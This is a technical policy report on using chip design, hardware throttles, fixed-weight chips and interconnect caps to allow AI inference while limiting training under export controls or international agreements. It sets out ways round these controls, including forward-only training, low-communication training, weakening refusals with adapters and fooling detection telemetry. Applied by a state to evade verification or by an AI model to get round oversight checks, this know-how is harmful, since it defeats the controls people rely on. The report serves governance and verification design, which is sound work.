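Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If both chips reach 40% of their peak, the same training run would take 2.3 million chip-hours on H100s and 15.5 million on H20s, or 6.7 times as many. At the chips' rated power (700 watts for the H100 and 400 for the H20), the run would use 3.8 times as much electricity on H20s.

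During decode, an H20 needs 16% fewer chip-hours than an H100 to generate the same number of tokens, as long as memory is the bottleneck. With Llama 3 70B and 4,000-token conversations, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit when somewhat more than 50 conversations share one copy of the model, and the H100 overtakes it at around 70. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so H20 users wait longer for the first word of an answer.

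A fleet of 100,000 H20s is therefore equivalent to up to 119,000 H100s for decode but only 15,000 for training. A provider could use this difference to decide how many chips to ship. However, the fleet could still train DeepSeek-V3 in six and a half days, so limiting a recipient to it would not enforce a ban on models of that size. Training a model with a hundred times as much compute would take almost two years, so the limit would do more to slow a recipient who wanted to train one.

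China bought the H20 in large numbers. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Nvidia would deliver more than a million that year, worth about $12 billion. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s to meet demand for DeepSeek's models. Serving those models is inference, which the chip's design favours. Chinese research groups also fine-tune models on H20s, and some developers use them to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

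American policy on the chip then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. This was the first time the controls on such chips covered what makes them good at inference. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October.

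In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a more powerful chip, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, with conditions on volume and customers. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. A policy that allows its sale no longer uses chip design to favour inference over training.

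Export rules could still make that distinction. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* found that designs optimised within export limits improved prefill by only 4% compared with a restricted chip, but improved decode by 27%. The paper recommends that rules specify features of a chip's architecture as well as its peak arithmetic. It gives the example of a class of gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. A rule for inference chips could similarly cap arithmetic tightly and leave memory bandwidth uncapped.

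### Training without a backward pass

A programmable chip that can run language models can also do the arithmetic of the backward pass in training, even if it wasn't designed to, because the backward pass uses operations that inference also needs. If a layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W, and E is the matrix of errors at its output, the backward pass computes E × Wᵀ to pass the errors to the previous layer, and Xᵀ × E to get the gradient for W. (The superscript T means that rows and columns change places.) The first product is the same as running a layer whose weights are Wᵀ. The second multiplies two matrices that the chip has just computed, which the attention step of a language model also does in every forward pass. The chip may still lack enough fast memory for training, and it may lack the software, though a determined government could write that.

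Even if a maker somehow limited a chip to forward passes, some training would remain possible. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, introduced a method called MeZO. It belongs to a family known as zeroth-order methods, which need only the value of the error and not its gradient. Write w for the model's weights and L(w) for its error on a batch of examples. Each step works as follows:

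1. The software draws a list z of random numbers, one for each weight.
2. It runs the batch through the model with weights w + εz and again with w − εz, where ε is a small number.
3. It computes g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε, which estimates how quickly the error changes in the direction z.
4. It replaces w with w − ηgz, where η sets the size of the step.

The software can regenerate z from a single stored number, called a seed, so MeZO needs about as much memory as inference. Malladi and colleagues could train a 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO on one 80-gigabyte A100, whereas ordinary fine-tuning with Adam was limited to 2.7 billion parameters. With a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks.

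MeZO needed many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning to reach this result. It ran for 20,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 320,000 examples in all, while ordinary fine-tuning went through 1,000 examples five times. MeZO's two forward passes take 4N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, and ordinary training takes 6N, so MeZO used about 43 times as many operations. For some large models it still used fewer GPU-hours, because ordinary fine-tuning had to spread the model across several GPUs.

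Evolution strategies try many random changes to a model in each step and combine them according to how well each altered model scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used this method to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 altered copies per step. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The share of puzzles a 7-billion-parameter model solved rose from under a third to about two thirds, and the method did better than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

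Training a model from scratch this way is much harder, because a random direction gives very little information about how to correct billions of weights that are all still wrong. Malladi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning works because only a small number of directions matter after a model's main training. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) built each random change from two thin matrices, much as LoRA does, so that the chip could test huge numbers of changes almost as fast as it does ordinary inference. They trained a small language model from scratch with up to 262,144 altered copies per step. It needed about 3.4 bits to encode each byte of text, whereas models trained with gradients reach about 1 bit.

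Forward-only training can get around a ban on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but so far it can't produce a frontier model from scratch. A country that starts from published weights might not need to train one from scratch. The method also leaves fewer traces than ordinary training because it keeps no gradients or optimizer state in memory, and machines working together need to exchange only seeds and scores. Any chip that accepts new weights can be used, because an ordinary computer can update the weights and load the new version onto the chip. A chipmaker can prevent this by building a single model's weights into the chip.

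### Slowing down chosen workloads

A chip could also contain a limit that slows training but not inference. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards. Sophos' *Nvidia announces official anti-cryptomining software drivers* describes how the driver for the RTX 3060 looked for signs of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limit. By May 2022, miners had software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. Governments trying to bypass a training limit that also relied on recognising code would have far more resources than those miners.

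*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) proposes limits that do not depend on recognising code. They restrict parts of a chip's memory system, with the aim of slowing a dangerous AI system without shutting down the whole chip. The paper simulates an Nvidia A100 running matrix multiplications of the sizes found in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and another open model. Much of the effect comes from the L2 cache, a pool of SRAM that all the chip's cores share. Cutting the usable cache to an eighth reduced prefill speed by 80% and decode speed by 3%, because prefill keeps reusing data in the cache and decode mostly does not. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode speed by 80% but prefill speed by only 3%, because prefill has enough other work to fill the wait.

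Each mechanism would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, which is negligible on a modern chip. Software could not read or change the setting. Six other kinds of program, such as scientific computing and graphics, mostly slowed down much less than the targeted AI work. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

Ma and colleagues did not test training, but their results suggest that a small cache should slow it about as much as it slows prefill. The cache limit began to have more effect than the delay once a multiplication involved somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, and training usually involves thousands. An operator could avoid some of the slowdown by dividing the training data into much smaller pieces, but the chip would then have to read the weights and update the gradients in memory more often. The limit also makes prompts take five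 times as long to process, so an inference service would need some unrestricted chips for prefill, and those chips could also be used for training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a related proposal, *Differential architecture*, as hardware that limits the performance of targeted applications. It cites the proposal as an anonymous paper due to appear at ISCA 2026, a computer architecture conference, but the conference programme lists no paper with that title. Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining such hardware with a program that recognises training from a chip's telemetry, so that the chip would slow down automatically when the program detected a forbidden workload. Unlike a cache limit that is always on, this limit would depend on detection, so an operator who fooled the program would escape the limit.

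Either kind of limit has to be built into the chip at the factory, so it suits new hardware rather than the conversion of existing data centres.

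## Chips with one model built in

A chip with a model's weights built into its circuit can only ever run that model.

### How weights become wiring

A chip has a layer of transistors beneath many layers of metal wiring. The factory prints each layer through a photomask, a plate with that layer's pattern. In mask ROM, the read-only memory used in old game cartridges, every chip can have the same grid of transistors, and the wiring determines whether each transistor reads as 0 or 1. Changing the data requires a new mask and a new chip.

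Taalas, a startup in Toronto, stores language models this way. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that a single transistor in Taalas's ROM both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. The company keeps the details secret.

Two published designs show how wiring can do such arithmetic. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) describes a chip in which every weight has its own small circuit. To multiply x by 0.375, the circuit adds x/4 and x/8, and dividing a binary number by 4 or 8 only means connecting its digits to different wires. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that groups the inputs by weight instead. Wires carry all the inputs that share a weight to the same place, where the chip adds them up and multiplies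 the sum once. Because a four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, 16 multipliers are enough for 2,880 inputs. The weights exist only as a pattern of connections.

### Taalas's HC1

Taalas calls its first chip, the HC1, a technology demonstrator. It carries Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta published in 2024. The chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece. A card with one HC1 uses about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards uses 2,500.

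*The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Bajic, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. An ordinary chip reading weights from memory, at half a byte per weight, would have to read 68 terabytes per second to match that, 20 times what an H100 can. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports Taalas's own claim of 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power. But GPUs perform best when they serve many users at once, so comparing single-user speeds overstates the HC1's advantage.

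The HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The second-generation platform, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format.

Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. Taalas says it can therefore turn a finished model into working cards in two months.

An HC1 has room for 8 billion parameters, and an HC2 for about 20 billion. A larger model has to be split across several chips. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would need 34 HC2s. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that 30 chips running DeepSeek's R1, which is the same size as V3, produced 12,000 tokens per second per user. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* describes that result as a simulation. Bajic planned to deploy a frontier model on HC2 in the winter. In August 2026 the chipmaker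 AMD agreed to buy Taalas.

### What the recipient can still change

The chip needs some writable memory because the KV cache changes with every token. Taalas uses SRAM, which also holds adapters, the small added matrices that LoRA trains. Users can set the context window's length. Several research designs divide the memory similarly. *ROMA* (2025) puts the base model in ROM and the adapters and cache in SRAM. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports adapters, and fits two weights into each transistor by allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1.

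Ordinary training is impossible on such a chip because there is nowhere to write the updated weights. The backward pass also has to send errors through each layer in reverse, but the circuits only work forwards.

Adapters are the main exception. For Llama 3.1 8B, a typical set adds about 42 million weights, 0.5% of the model, and takes up 84 megabytes. That is enough to teach the model a task or a style, or to weaken its refusals, but not to turn it into a different model. With unlimited memory, a recipient could do that too. An adapter adds a matrix BA to the fixed matrix W, so the recipient could choose a BA that cancels W and puts another model's weights in its place. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that could take twice as many adapter weights as W has. An inspector should therefore check how much writable memory the chip has and what it connects to.

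Some designs let more of the model be changed than adapters do. Liu and colleagues keep the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, in ordinary memory. The table has more than half a billion entries in the model they chose, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. Li suggests a hybrid chip that would keep 30 to 40% of the model's weights in SRAM to allow fine-tuning, which would make it a much weaker control on training.

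A recipient might also train adapters on the chip itself, because MeZO, a training method that uses only forward passes, works with LoRA. A run as long as the main MeZO experiments, with 300-token examples, would process 192 million tokens. One HC1 would need about three hours if it processes input as fast as it generates text and provides the scores that MeZO requires.

A provider could rule this out by leaving out the adapter memory, but the recipient could then adapt the model only through prompts. The provider could instead build in a check that accepts only adapters the provider has signed. Someone who broke that check could alter the model only as far as an adapter allows.

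### Chips that fix only the architecture

Other chips fix a model's architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations and the sizes of the matrices, but load the weights from outside. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip built around one architecture, so a new model with the same architecture requires "a training run rather than a new chip". The Sohu chip, from the startup Etched, fixes only the general design of the transformer, which nearly all language models share.

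This difference matters for an inference-only agreement because a recipient could secretly train a model of the right shape on other machines and run it on a fixed-architecture chip. Training that uses only forward passes could also update all of the chip's weights. Fixed-architecture chips therefore belong with the programmable inference accelerators, even if they are less flexible.

*PRIMAL* (2026) describes a chip that superficially resembles the HC1. It keeps the base model in resistive memory, which retains data without power, and an operator has to program it only once per base model. But nothing about the memory prevents the operator from programming it again. Li puts the endurance of such memory at a million to a billion writes, far more than a recipient would need to change models.

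### What larger models would cost

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed a 16-chip system for GPT-oss 120B. They laid out the circuits and simulated the system but did not build it. By their estimate, giving every weight its own circuit would require more than 200 sets of photomasks and cost $6 billion. They instead confine the weights to a few upper layers of wiring, so that all 16 chips can share most of their masks, including the most expensive ones. They estimate that the first system would then cost $184 million. New weights for the same architecture would cost $44.3 million, because the shared masks can be reused.

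The paper also estimates the initial cost for other models:

| Model | Parameters | Initial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | $38 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million |
| GPT-oss 120B | 120 billion | $184 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million |

The figure for the smallest model is plausible, since Taalas spent about $30 million in total to produce the HC1. A model 125 times larger costs only 12 times as much, so model size is limited by budget rather than by a fixed maximum.

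Whether this is good value depends on how many GPUs a system replaces. Liu and colleagues measured 45 tokens per second on an H100 and 249,960 in their simulation, so one system would replace more than 5,000 H100s. But an H100 can read the whole 60-gigabyte model from memory only about 56 times per second, so 45 tokens per second looks like the speed for a single user. The simulated system handles up to 216 conversations at once. If the H100 served 64 users with each read of the model, it would produce about 2,900 tokens per second, and one system would replace only 87 H100s.

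Suppose a country receives these chips and replaces them with each model generation for three years. One system costs $186 million over that time, including servers and electricity. New weights add $44.3 million each time, and a new architecture adds another $184 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s cost a total of $530 million over three years, or about $53,000 each. An H100 can load every new model at no extra cost.

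| Replacement schedule | Cost over three years | H100s for the same money | Systems needed to match those H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights every year | $275 million | 5,200 | 60 |
| New weights every six months | $408 million | 7,700 | 90 |
| New architecture every year | $554 million | 10,400 | 120 |

The numbers in the last column are minimums, because each additional system needs its own chips and servers, and every update replaces the chips in all of them. Sixty systems would produce 1.3 trillion tokens per day, or 26,000 for each person in a country of 50 million. Most people would use far fewer in conversation, though AI agents could use that many. A small country with its own model would therefore probably pay much more than it would for GPUs. Each recipient would pay less if many shared one design, because the cost of the masks depends on the number of models, not the number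 of countries.

### Fixed-weight chips as a control

No program can give new weights to a fixed-weight chip without adapters, so a verifier hardly needs to worry about what the recipient's software does after delivery, unlike with most other hardware. Most of the inspection can take place at the factory. Inspectors could send prompts to a sample of chips and compare the answers with the approved model's. They could also take a few chips apart, layer by layer, to look for circuits that don't belong. After delivery, they would mainly have to check that nobody had swapped the chips or added others.

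A provider also needs to check the rest of the machine. Li's design runs the attention computation on a host computer, and a recipient could ask for powerful GPUs to do that job. AMD (2026) plans to sell Taalas's technology in systems with AMD's Instinct GPUs, which can train models, so a provider would have to insist on servers without those GPUs.

Because the weights are fixed, the provider also can't correct them if researchers find that the model will help with weapons, or a recipient finds that it gives dangerous medical advice. The provider can instead filter the outputs, load an adapter if the chip accepts one, or make new chips. The recipient depends on a model it didn't choose and can't replace, so it may fear hidden behaviour. Using a published model reduces this worry, since the recipient can study the weights and compare the chip's answers with those from its own copy.

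New models now arrive almost monthly, according to The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’: AMD buys a startup that etches AI models into silicon*, so even a chip produced in two months is behind the newest models when it is delivered. Li thinks fixed chips suit products updated every one or two years, such as systems for medical diagnosis. How much this lag matters depends on the agreement. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, few better models would appear, so a chip could stay useful until it wore out. Under Plan A, where capabilities keep rising, recipients would need regular replacements, and whoever controlled the factory could use delays as leverage.

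Theft of the weights is another risk. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) presents permanent silicon as a physical barrier that protects a company's model, but the protection is limited. Li estimates that recovering the weights from a chip made in an older, 28-nanometre process would take three to six months with equipment that rents for $5,000 to $10,000 per day. Li puts the total at more than $50,000, but renting the equipment for the whole period would cost $450,000 to $1.8 million. A modern chip would be harder to read because its features are smaller, but an attacker would know where to look if the design keeps the whole model in a few layers of wiring. An attacker could also try to infer the weights from the chip's power use, although nobody has shown that this works for billions of parameters.

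A government could easily afford such an effort to obtain a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It could then fine-tune the model on other hardware. The safest choice for these chips is therefore a model whose weights are already public. Even then, the recipient can use the chip's outputs as training data elsewhere, and a single HC1 can produce about 1.5 billion tokens per day.

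Like other purpose-built hardware, fixed-weight chips are much better suited to gifts of new compute than to converting existing chips. No government or published agreement proposal appears to have adopted them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest with its entry on inference-only chips, but its examples (Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu) all load their weights from outside.

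## Limiting links and memory

The programmable accelerators in most existing data centres can't be turned into fixed-weight chips, but an agreement can require changes to the cables between them. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange gradients, whereas a few dozen can run a model on their own. An operator could therefore divide a data centre into pods (groups of closely linked accelerators) and slow down every link that leaves a pod. These links could still carry prompts and answers, but exchanging gradients over them would take far too long for training a large model.

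### From fixed sets to switchable links

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, suggested two ways to exempt some chips from American export controls, one of which was the "fixed set". As the overview *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes it, a chip would communicate at high speed only with preauthorised chips in its own pod, and slowly with all others. A buyer could then own many such chips without being able to combine them into one large training cluster. No chip had this limit built in when the overview appeared.

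*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, adapts the idea to chips already in use. Each pod would get networking equipment with a physical switch. One position lets the pod exchange data with the outside at a normal 400 gigabits per second, and the other limits it to about 1 megabit per second, which is enough for text. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera without seeing any code, weights or data. They would also have to check that nobody had added other connections, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

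The switch makes the limit easy to lift if large training runs become safe, but it also makes the limit easy to break. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the United States leaving the nuclear deal with Iran, and think a limit that must last decades would need something more permanent than networking equipment.

### How much data has to cross

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, by Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin, works through an example for DeepSeek-R1, which, like V3, has 671 billion parameters and a 1.34-terabyte gradient. In ordinary training, each copy of the model sends one gradient and receives one at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹.

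For inference, they assume that a GPU handles up to 10,000 tokens per second. A node with 72 GPUs then handles up to 720,000 tokens per second, which at two bytes per token is 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s. Training needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while reading prompts needs 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from inference speed, which Scher and Thiergart assumed to be about 300 tokens per second for each GPU, based on Meta's figures from 2024.

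Training can use less bandwidth than it usually does, so a cap near the top of this gap might not prevent it. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a determined developer could exchange gradients a hundredth as often and compress each one a hundredfold. Training Llama would then need only 13.1 megabytes per second. They proposed a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which is one and a half times what inference needs and would make even this low-bandwidth training about 100 times slower.

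Pods could also train one model jointly by dividing up its layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. They would then exchange activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and the corresponding gradients from the backward pass. If the activations for each token are 5,000 16-bit numbers, they take up 10 kilobytes, so a cap of 125 kilobytes per second lets through 12.5 tokens per second. Hundredfold compression would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, compared with the roughly 2.6 million per second at which Meta trained Llama.

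### Training with little communication

The hundredfold savings that Scher and Thiergart assumed come from research on training across distant sites. Ordinary training over home internet connections would be hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years with uploads of 60 megabits per second. Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone most of the time. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023:

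1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, often 100 to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, is the net change over all those steps.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, update the shared weights and start again.

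With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites communicate a hundredth as often, but their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. According to Scher and Thiergart, other researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model this way. With 125 steps between exchanges, their results were slightly worse than those of ordinary training, and with 500 they were worse still.

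The sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet. The training software divided each pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The software saved whatever it left out and added it to the next round, so that small changes eventually got through.

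About 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110. The chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run called INTELLECT-1, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 82%.

Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. It was the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people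 would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

Two other projects have used larger models but haven't shown that they can finish training one. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes an early run with 100 billion parameters that reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. It split the model into 16 stages, so no site needed enough memory for the whole model. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 A100s in five data centres. 0G, a company working on decentralised AI, reports a test of a training method called DiLoCoX on a 107-billion-parameter model over simulated links of 1 gigabit per second. DiLoCoX ran 357 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links, but the test lasted only 4,000 steps and used a small dataset.

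Large developers are also interested in training over slower links, for reasons unrelated to evading treaties. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres that tolerates slower links and hardware failures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that such progress makes the long-term value of fixed sets increasingly doubtful. This progress is a reason to set caps well below what current methods need. Still, none of these runs comes close to showing that anyone can train a frontier model over a link of 1 megabit per second.

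### The experiment of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap on network traffic between two rented nodes, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100-gigabit connection. A small program on each node recorded traffic every 15 seconds, and a separate server raised an alarm if it was too high.

They ran two ordinary training jobs across both nodes, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller Mixtral model. For inference, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write answers of up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images, and a third model to generate five-second videos.

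| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer quiet periods than for images |

Video is unlikely to break a cap, even though the files are large, because generating it takes so much computation that the node has little to send most of the time. Images came closest to the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose. They concluded that a hard cap at this level would stop ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time.

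They then tried to get under the limit with DiLoCo, exchanging updates only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the alarm still detected the run because its bursts were more than 100 times the limit. Smoothing out the bursts would not have hidden it. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes take about 83 minutes to send. Spread evenly over the same time, the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would average 20 megabytes per second, still 20 times the limit. However, DiLoCo is fairly easy to detect without heavy compression, and Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more.

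The experiment shows a gap between the two workloads, at least on a small scale. It provides little evidence about whether a government could cheat, because the monitoring program ran on the prover's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this version as "trivially spoofable", and it covered only the network connections that their own jobs used. A real limiter would have to be a separate device that both sides trusted. They report that Amodo, an engineering firm, built a prototype closer to this in 2026. It limits traffic at each tray of a server rack using network cards with their own processors.

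Each node also had 160 gigabytes of GPU memory. Training an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 128 gigabytes, so either node could have trained the model alone, without producing any traffic that could trigger the alarm. A cap on links therefore has to be combined with a limit on what fits inside a pod.

### Limiting a pod's memory

In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (August 2026), Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification technology, proposes combining the two limits. Each pod would have just enough memory to run the largest permitted model efficiently. Training needs several times as much memory per parameter as inference, so the pod couldn't hold the training state of an equally large model.

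Lucid's example is a permitted model with 6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 6 terabytes. One rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, which leaves room for the KV cache. It also has slower memory in its other processors, for a total of 30.5 terabytes. The design adds three more restrictions:

- A device at the edge of each pod limits traffic to 1 gigabit per second, or 125 megabytes per second, in each direction. The limit applies to the average over a minute.
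- A router that both sides trust sends every incoming request to a random pod, and pods can't contact each other directly.
- Pods only run the model. If an AI agent needs to search the web or run code, software outside the pod does so and sends back the result as a new request.

The two sides could connect two limiting devices in series, one made by each side, so that neither has to trust the other's device. Inspectors would still need cameras, sealed server cases and spot checks to make sure no pod has hidden connections or extra storage.

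Suppose the operator secretly tries to train a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters. Lucid assumes an economical recipe of 8 bytes per parameter, so the training state takes up 480 terabytes. Even if the operator uses all the memory in each rack, it has to spread the model over 16 pods. The activations for each token then cross 15 boundaries on the forward pass, and the corresponding errors cross the same 15 on the way back. Lucid's estimate of the slowdown works as follows:

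1. Each crossing carries 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, so 30 crossings move about 1 megabyte per token.
2. Together, the 16 pods can receive 2 gigabytes per second, enough for about 2,000 tokens. Without a cap, they could process 192,000 tokens per second, so the cap alone makes training 94 times slower.
3. Each pod holds a sixteenth of the model, and the router chooses pods at random. A message therefore reaches the right part of the model only once in 16 attempts, which raises the slowdown to about 1,500 times.
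4. If the operator manages to compress the messages fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 370 times.

Lucid rounds this down to at least 350. Training that would take 440 racks three months without the restrictions would then take 10,000 racks about four years.

This is a vendor's estimate of its own design, which nobody has built or attacked yet. An AI model produced the detailed analysis. The analysis also gives lower figures of 140 times if two unproven techniques work, and about 25 times if the operator decides which pods share a router. Lucid therefore wants auditors to assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly.

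The estimate also excludes any model small enough to train inside one pod, which is a large exception. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes 10.7 terabytes of memory, which fits in the GPU memory of Lucid's example rack. At the speed Lucid assumes, the rack could repeat V3's training run in about 133 days. In 40 days, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows for a new model.

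Lucid expects the cap and router together to stop such runs from spreading efficiently over several pods. The cap alone probably wouldn't, because Covenant-72B's sites worked together over connections slower than 1 gigabit per second. Lucid's design is therefore best suited to an agreement that forbids models larger than today's. It is much less useful for an agreement that forbids all training, which would need a tighter cap, smaller pods or additional checks.

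Smaller pods run big models less efficiently, so Scher and Thiergart chose 128 H100s, even though about ten can hold some leading models of 2024. A pod of 128 would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the speed they use for Llama. A pod of 16 would need almost five years, but it couldn't hold the largest current models.

### How tight the cap should be

Proposed caps differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The lowest, from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is based on Google's reported total of 480 trillion tokens per month and an estimate that the company has the computing power of 3 million H100s.

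| Proposal | Group behind the cap | Cap in each direction | Largest inference load considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | A rack equal to about 100 H100s | 100 KB/s | Text at Google's average rate, about 20 KB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s | Text prompts, 85 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | Images, peaks of 700 KB/s |
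| Lucid Computing | A rack of 72 GPUs | 125 MB/s | Prompts with many images, up to 60 MB/s |

The caps differ mostly because they allow for different kinds of traffic. The two lowest allow only for text. Lucid's is twice what a rack would need if it processed only image inputs. A cap based on Google's average could slow down a service at peak times. The limit of 1 megabyte per second worked for two old GPUs, but it would be slightly too low for the 72-GPU node in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own example, which needs 1.4 megabytes per second for text alone.

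A high cap gives much less protection. In Lucid's calculation, a cap ten times higher makes the slowdown ten times smaller. Rahman's simulations of training across small, scattered clusters show a similar pattern, with hardware costs about 200 times higher at 10 megabits per second than at 1 gigabit per second. An agreement could limit most pods to text and put images and video in a smaller number of pods with higher caps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a similar procedure, in which the verifier proposes a default limit and the prover can negotiate a higher one by showing that its service needs it.

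Tight caps also rule out some ways of making inference cheaper. For example, running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips requires moving the KV cache between them. For a 10,000-token conversation with DeepSeek-V3, the cache is about 700 megabytes. Moving it takes 6 seconds at Lucid's cap and 12 minutes at 1 megabyte per second, so both stages would have to run in the same pod. Lucid's random router also usually sends each new message in a conversation to a different pod, which has to process the whole conversation again. The extra computation would be especially large for AI agents, which may make hundreds of requests during one task.

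### The H800, a cap that was too mild

The United States tried limiting links in its export controls of October 2022. The rules covered powerful chips only if their links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic performance but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Its engineers adapted the model and software to the H800's slower links. V3 uses only a few of its many groups of weights, called experts, for each token, and the engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also scheduled data transfers to run during computation, so the chips rarely had to wait.

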